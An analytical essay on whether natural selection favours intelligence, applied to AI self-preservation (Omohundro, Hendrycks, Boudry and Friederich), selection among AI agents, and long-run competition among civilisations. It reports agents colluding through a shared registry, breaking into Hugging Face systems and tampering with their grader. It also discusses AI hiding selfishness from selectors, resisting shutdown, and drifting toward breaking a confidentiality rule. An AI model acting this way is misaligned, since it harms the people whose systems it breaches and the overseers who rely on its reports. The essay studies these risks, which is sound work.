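The human lineage is weak evidence of a trend toward intelligence, even though it seems to be the clearest case of rising intelligence, because only an intelligent species could have raised the question. Whether life leads to such a species on one inhabited planet in two or one in a million, everyone who asks belongs to a lineage that became intelligent, so the fact that ours did can't help us decide between the two rates. Some philosophers disagree and treat their own existence as evidence for whichever theory implies more observers. On their view, the higher rate gains support, but that support comes from the number of observers it implies, not from the fossil record.

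The model of 64 lineages shows the same bias. After six rounds, one lineage is at level 7, which it could only have reached by moving up every time. Anyone who traced its history would find an unbroken climb, even though chance decided every step.

Survival can create a similar illusion of a trend in animals that don't ask about their own evolution. Horses hardly changed in size for their first 35 million years. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Textbooks once presented this history as a steady progression from small to large. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor instead of the modern horse, nobody would have seen a trend towards large size.

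Crows and octopuses are better evidence about trends in intelligence than humans are, because people could have asked the question even if neither had evolved. Chimpanzees are worse evidence than crows, because they share with humans many of the ancestors whose intelligence needs explaining. The trends in carnivores and rodents also mostly avoid this problem, though whatever made the Earth suitable for humans may have helped other intelligent animals too.

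### A tendency with conditions

There is no good evidence that selection pushes life in general towards intelligence, but there is fairly good evidence that it can favour larger brains for long periods in some animals. These animals already have good senses and several ways to act, compete for food that takes clever behaviour to get, and can get enough of it to support the extra brain tissue. Selection tends to favour smaller nervous systems when a host, a farmer or a safe island provides some of the food or safety that an animal would otherwise have to find for itself. Biologists worked out some of these conditions after seeing which animals had large brains, so the best test is whether the conditions predict brain size in groups that nobody has examined yet.

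The evidence on agency is weaker, because behaviour leaves few fossils and brain size is only a rough guide to how well an animal corrects its actions. A male *Intoshia* with two nerve cells still has to leave its host and reach a female. Its lineage has lost most of its neurons, which presumably leaves it with fewer ways to respond when something goes wrong, but nobody has measured this.

A long rise in brain size also does not by itself cause further increases. Primates' brains have grown relative to their bodies for over 55 million years, but if a primate lineage came to live where food was scarce and greater intelligence did little to help find more, individuals with smaller brains could leave more offspring, as they apparently did in *Myotragus*.

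## The argument applied to AI and to the long-term future

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect very capable AI systems to protect themselves and seek power, as many animals do. Primates' brains grew where intelligence helped them get food, but no AI system has had to find food or raise young, so the history of primates doesn't settle what AI will be like. Those who expect such behaviour argue mainly that almost any goal gives a system a reason to survive, and that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection.

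### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known version of the first argument in 2008. *The Selfish Machine* quotes his conclusion that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise.

Suppose a system's goal is to catalogue plants, and it expects to catalogue 1,000 a year for ten years. If its owner switches it off after one year, or changes its goal to cataloguing beetles, it will have catalogued 1,000 plants instead of 10,000. If the system judges these futures by its current goal, it will prefer to stay switched on and keep that goal. More money and computers would also help it catalogue plants. Very different goals would give a system reasons to use these same means, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

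Omohundro's argument doesn't need natural selection, but it assumes that the system already has a goal that extends into the future, and that the system understands its owner can switch it off. Switching off a system whose only goal was to label the specimen in front of it would not interfere with that goal once the specimen was labelled. The argument therefore gives a reason for a goal to stay stable once a system has it, but doesn't explain where the goal comes from.

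The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that survival drives come from natural selection, not from intelligence. Animals try to stay alive and dominate rivals because ancestors without these drives left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, so a very intelligent one need not want power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and inclined to flatter their users.

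Chess programs fit this view. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But they are weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, because a chess program's goal doesn't extend beyond the board. A system that ran a company for years would have a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it didn't fear it.

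### Hendrycks's argument from selection

Zador and LeCun's reassurance holds only if AI systems don't undergo natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will, because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, since companies, armies and private users want different things from them. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse designs and training data even when they train a model from scratch. Some systems also spread more than others, because people buy and imitate those that work best.

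Hendrycks next argues that selection tends to favour selfish traits. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it, the second AI has every option the first has and a few more. It will therefore tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Kinship and returned favours can make animals help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that either would make AI systems help humans once they no longer needed us.

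His last premise is that competition may be strong enough to defeat people's efforts to choose safer systems. If all the premises hold, the most influential AI systems will probably have traits that hardly anyone wanted.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, shows how much the three conditions establish. Let *w* be the number of copies a system leaves and *z* a trait that its copies inherit unchanged. In each round, the average of *z* changes by

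cov(*w*, *z*) / (average of *w*),

where the covariance, cov, is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all AI assistants are hard to switch off (*z* = 1) and half are easy (*z* = 0). The hard ones leave an average of 1.2 copies a year and the easy ones leave 1. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average of *w* is 1.1, so the hard ones' share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent in a year. After ten years it is 86 per cent.

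But if customers prefer assistants that are easy to switch off, so that these leave 1.2 copies each and the hard ones leave 1, the hard ones' share falls to 14 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They imply that some trait will spread, but not that the trait will be selfish.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. An AI that takes over people's jobs counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans. In an appendix, he says that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking, since an agent may sacrifice itself for relatives that carry the same information. So even if selection made AI systems selfish, it wouldn't follow that they had the goal of surviving, just as a monkey with a sweet tooth doesn't have the goal of leaving descendants.

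### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that domesticated dogs do too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, largely by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. By the usual criterion, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and humans also decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions, because he uses a minimal definition of selection to show that AI evolves, then predicts its traits from what blind selection does in the wild.

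Domesticated animals and AI can still be dangerous, because people have bred dogs to fight and could breed AI as weapons. But those dangers would come from what the breeders wanted, and would not show that selection favours selfishness in general.

Hendrycks anticipates this reply and argues that breeders have less choice than they seem to, because a company that picks the safest AI may lose to one that picks the most competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who don't want to crash, and flying has become much safer. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

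The comparison with airlines is helpful, but it depends on customers noticing the danger. Plane crashes make the news, while someone whose AI adviser flatters or misleads them may never find out. Competition is therefore more likely to select against AI that fails openly than against AI that only appears useful.

A system that knew how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this presupposes the selfishness the argument is supposed to explain. Their objection is fair against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a breeder who sees only behaviour could still fail to remove selfishness that arose in another way, such as the one Omohundro describes.

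In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think AI development may be moving towards the second. In passages that Boudry quotes, they argue that animal breeders mostly selected for traits that don't affect control, such as fur colour, whereas AI developers select for the cognitive ability that could let a system escape control. They add that thousands of users can now copy and modify publicly available models, which looks more like ecology than husbandry.

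Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, whose varied tastes led them to select for different traits. He also classes one of their main examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as breeding. This program repeatedly rewrites its own code, but humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce successors.

However, people can control selection without controlling variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a future in which humans at first decide which AI systems get computing power, but the systems themselves determine what their successors are like. The humans could then reject a bad successor but might have no good ones to choose from.

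Both sides agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. Müller and his colleagues compare trying to remove such systems to using antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. Boudry agrees that the systems would be hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably escape eventually. But he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

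### Do AI agents have goals already?

The same essay argues that the "goals" of AI systems are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the persistent drives of animals. If nobody asks a language model anything, it does nothing. One reader replied that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this length has been doubling about every seven months.

An incident in the summer of 2026 supports that reader's view. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that the agents turned a software registry they could all reach into a message board, and that about 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform many AI developers use. An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding,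 fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents.

The agents found other routes when the intended ones were closed, so they were pursuing goals. But this doesn't show that they had evolved a drive to survive. Their tasks and training could have supplied the goals, and investigators also recorded refusals, restraint and help that didn't benefit the helper. The incident therefore counts against Boudry's claim that AI goals are too narrow to matter, but it is little evidence for or against the claim that natural selection produces those goals.

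### A market that selected for wrong answers

Selection among AI agents can produce a harmful trait even when none of them has it as a goal. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. In each round they had to solve a problem such as 60,494 × 65,125 − 15,306 × 43,936. The researchers replaced any agent that ran out of money with a new one, which received a reworded copy of the instructions used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

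In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer but paid 500 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. At the start, the average agent used 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round, enough to use up its opening balance of 1,000 by the fifth round. By the end, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator", average use had fallen to 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen to 10 per cent.

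The researchers also ran populations in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy tended to rise in these populations, so rewording the instructions didn't cause the collapse in the second market. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, so selection for short answers favoured wrong ones. The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them about the payments or whether they had answered correctly.

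This supports Hendrycks's warning that a market can spread traits that nobody asked for. It also fits the breeders' side of the argument, since the researchers set the payments, and a fine for wrong answers was enough to raise accuracy in the other market. Pilgrim and colleagues found no drive for survival, but their design gave such a drive little chance to evolve, because an agent could protect itself only by answering cheaply or correctly.

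### When selection favours a mixture of objectives

Brennan and colleagues model breeders who want two things that can conflict. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a document. The assistant can send it, which completes its task, or withhold it, which obeys a rule about confidential information. Every copy of the assistant faces the same situation at the same time. People reward sending in 80 per cent of rounds and withholding in the other 20 per cent. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none.

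If a share *f* of the copies send the document, the population changes by a factor of *mf* when people reward sending and *m*(1 − *f*) when they reward withholding. If *p* is the probability that they reward sending, the long-run growth rate is

*p* log(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) log(*m*(1 − *f*)).

This is highest when *f* equals *p*, so the population grows fastest if 80 per cent of the copies send. The table starts with 100 copies, uses *m* = 2, and covers ten rounds, eight of which reward sending.

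| Share of copies that send | Chance that a copy takes the rewarded action | Copies after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 68% | 687 |
| 90% | 74% | 441 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A copy has the best chance of a reward if it always sends, but this policy eventually wipes out the population, just as always nesting in the valley would have wiped out a family line of birds.

The result depends on the copies facing the same judgement. If a different customer judged each copy independently, a population that always sent would grow fastest. If all the copies face the same judgement only half the time, the fastest-growing population sends in 88 per cent of cases. If people never reward sending in some situation, selection favours copies that never send in it.

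In this model, selection keeps a mixture of behaviour stable across the population, but only while people's rewards stay the same. A test environment that rewards only finished tasks favours copies that always finish the task. An assistant that learns from experience can resist such a change for a while. Suppose it starts as if it had seen one reward for sending and one for withholding, and then sees people reward withholding 98 times in a row. If it chooses each action in proportion to the rewards it has seen for that action, it now sends 1 per cent of the time. Ten rewards for sending in a test environment would raise this to 10 per cent, and 98 would raise it to 50 per cent. More experience makes a complete reversal slower, but the assistant starts breaking the rule more often long before that.

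Developers could instead build in an absolute prohibition that later training could not weaken. But if the prohibition was mistaken, experience could not correct it. Brennan and colleagues also stress that selection favors whatever people actually reward, which may differ from what they ought to value.

### Would competition favour intelligence as a goal?

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that such a machine could exist but argues that it would tend to lose to rivals that valued intelligence itself.

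One reason the essay gives is that the machine's goal would slow the machine down. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and it would have to reject improvements to itself that weakened this goal. Another reason is that intelligence helps an animal in many ways of life, unlike a claw, which helps in one. The essay also gives an example from human history, in which an ancestral urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. Intelligence therefore seems to change the goals it serves.

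One objection is that a paperclip maximiser could study physics and collect computers in order to make paperclips. The essay argues in response that a system that values intelligence for its own sake will hold up better when it changes itself or meets something unexpected.

That may be true of agents with poor foresight, such as the impatient squirrel that learned to crack nuts only if it enjoyed the work. An extremely intelligent machine should be good at predicting when learning will be useful later, so it should have less need to value learning for its own sake. So this part of the argument is weakest for the machines the essay is about.

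A commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Small AI agents that copied themselves using few resources and took useful tricks from one another might likewise overwhelm cleverer ones by being fast, numerous and varied. The reply was that ants aren't competing to control the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. But a parasite such as *Intoshia* doesn't need to control its host's future to benefit from the host. Competition may favour intelligence among agents that fight over the same large prize, while favouring simplicity in others.

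Another reader agreed with the essay but struggled to turn its claim into something definite enough to bet on. The essay does list findings that would count against it, such as capable models keeping their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changes, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating those that pursue intelligence. It also concedes that a machine with a pointless goal might need to win only once, because if it defeated every rival before competition had changed its goal, it would face no further competition.

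### Selection among future civilisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers the same pressures over the long run. He argues that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent beings while gradually eliminating everything that people care about. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, draws on this work to describe digital minds that people could easily copy and modify. Competition might favour minds that concentrated better or were more afraid of underperforming. In an extreme case Bostrom described, they might lose conscious experience if it didn't help them compete.

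Competition has changed human life before in ways that most people would probably not have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory, and farming spread over thousands of years.

Expansion into space could work in a similar way. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 1998 that settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers will gradually outnumber those who spend some on other things. Suppose two kinds of settler start with equal numbers of colonies. One puts everything into expansion and doubles its colonies in each generation. The other spends a little on art and multiplies its colonies by 1.9. After 100 generations, the second kind holds only about 0.6 per cent of the colonies, even if the two never fight.

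The calculation assumes that colonies inherit their founders' values, that there is always more space to claim, and that art-lovers insist on having art now. Patient art-lovers could put everything into expansion first and make art once there was no more space to claim. They would spread as fast as settlers who valued expansion for its own sake, so selection wouldn't favour either group over the other. Selection favours expansionist behaviour, but it favours expansionist values only when settlers with other values can't or won't delay acting on them.

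### Stopping the competition

Bostrom argues that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes. A single dominant power, which he calls a singleton, could set such a policy. It could tax or ban forms of competition that destroyed what people valued, much as a breeder stops aggressive dogs from reproducing. Assadi adds that the competition could also be stopped if several powers coordinated very closely, or if defence became so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals.

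If an unchosen future is inevitable when all three safeguards are missing, Assadi's reasoning gives a minimum for its probability. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government will form, a 60 per cent chance that close coordination will then fail too, and a 50 per cent chance that defence will then have no great advantage. The minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but dismissing the possibility requires being very confident in at least one of the safeguards.

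AI could make a dominant power's goals last longer than any human ruler's. An AI system doesn't have to age, and its operators could copy it, or restore an earlier version if its goals drifted. In the comments on *Intelligence or Evolution?*, one reader argued that a superintelligent system could use error-correcting codes to prevent almost all accidental changes to its descendants' goals, using very few resources. Another replied that such codes stop copying errors but don't ensure that a goal keeps its meaning when the system's reasoning improves. The first reader expected few such improvements, all of them before the system spread to other stars.

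*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that even a singleton (a single dominant power) would probably have to stay intelligent, because it would still need to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. None of that work would give it a reason to abandon its original goal, so it could keep that goal for a very long time by preventing selection among its descendants. The goal might be terrible, and Assadi warns that attempts to stop competition may increase other risks. Even a successful attempt might not be permanent, since competition could return if the civilisation met one from another planet.
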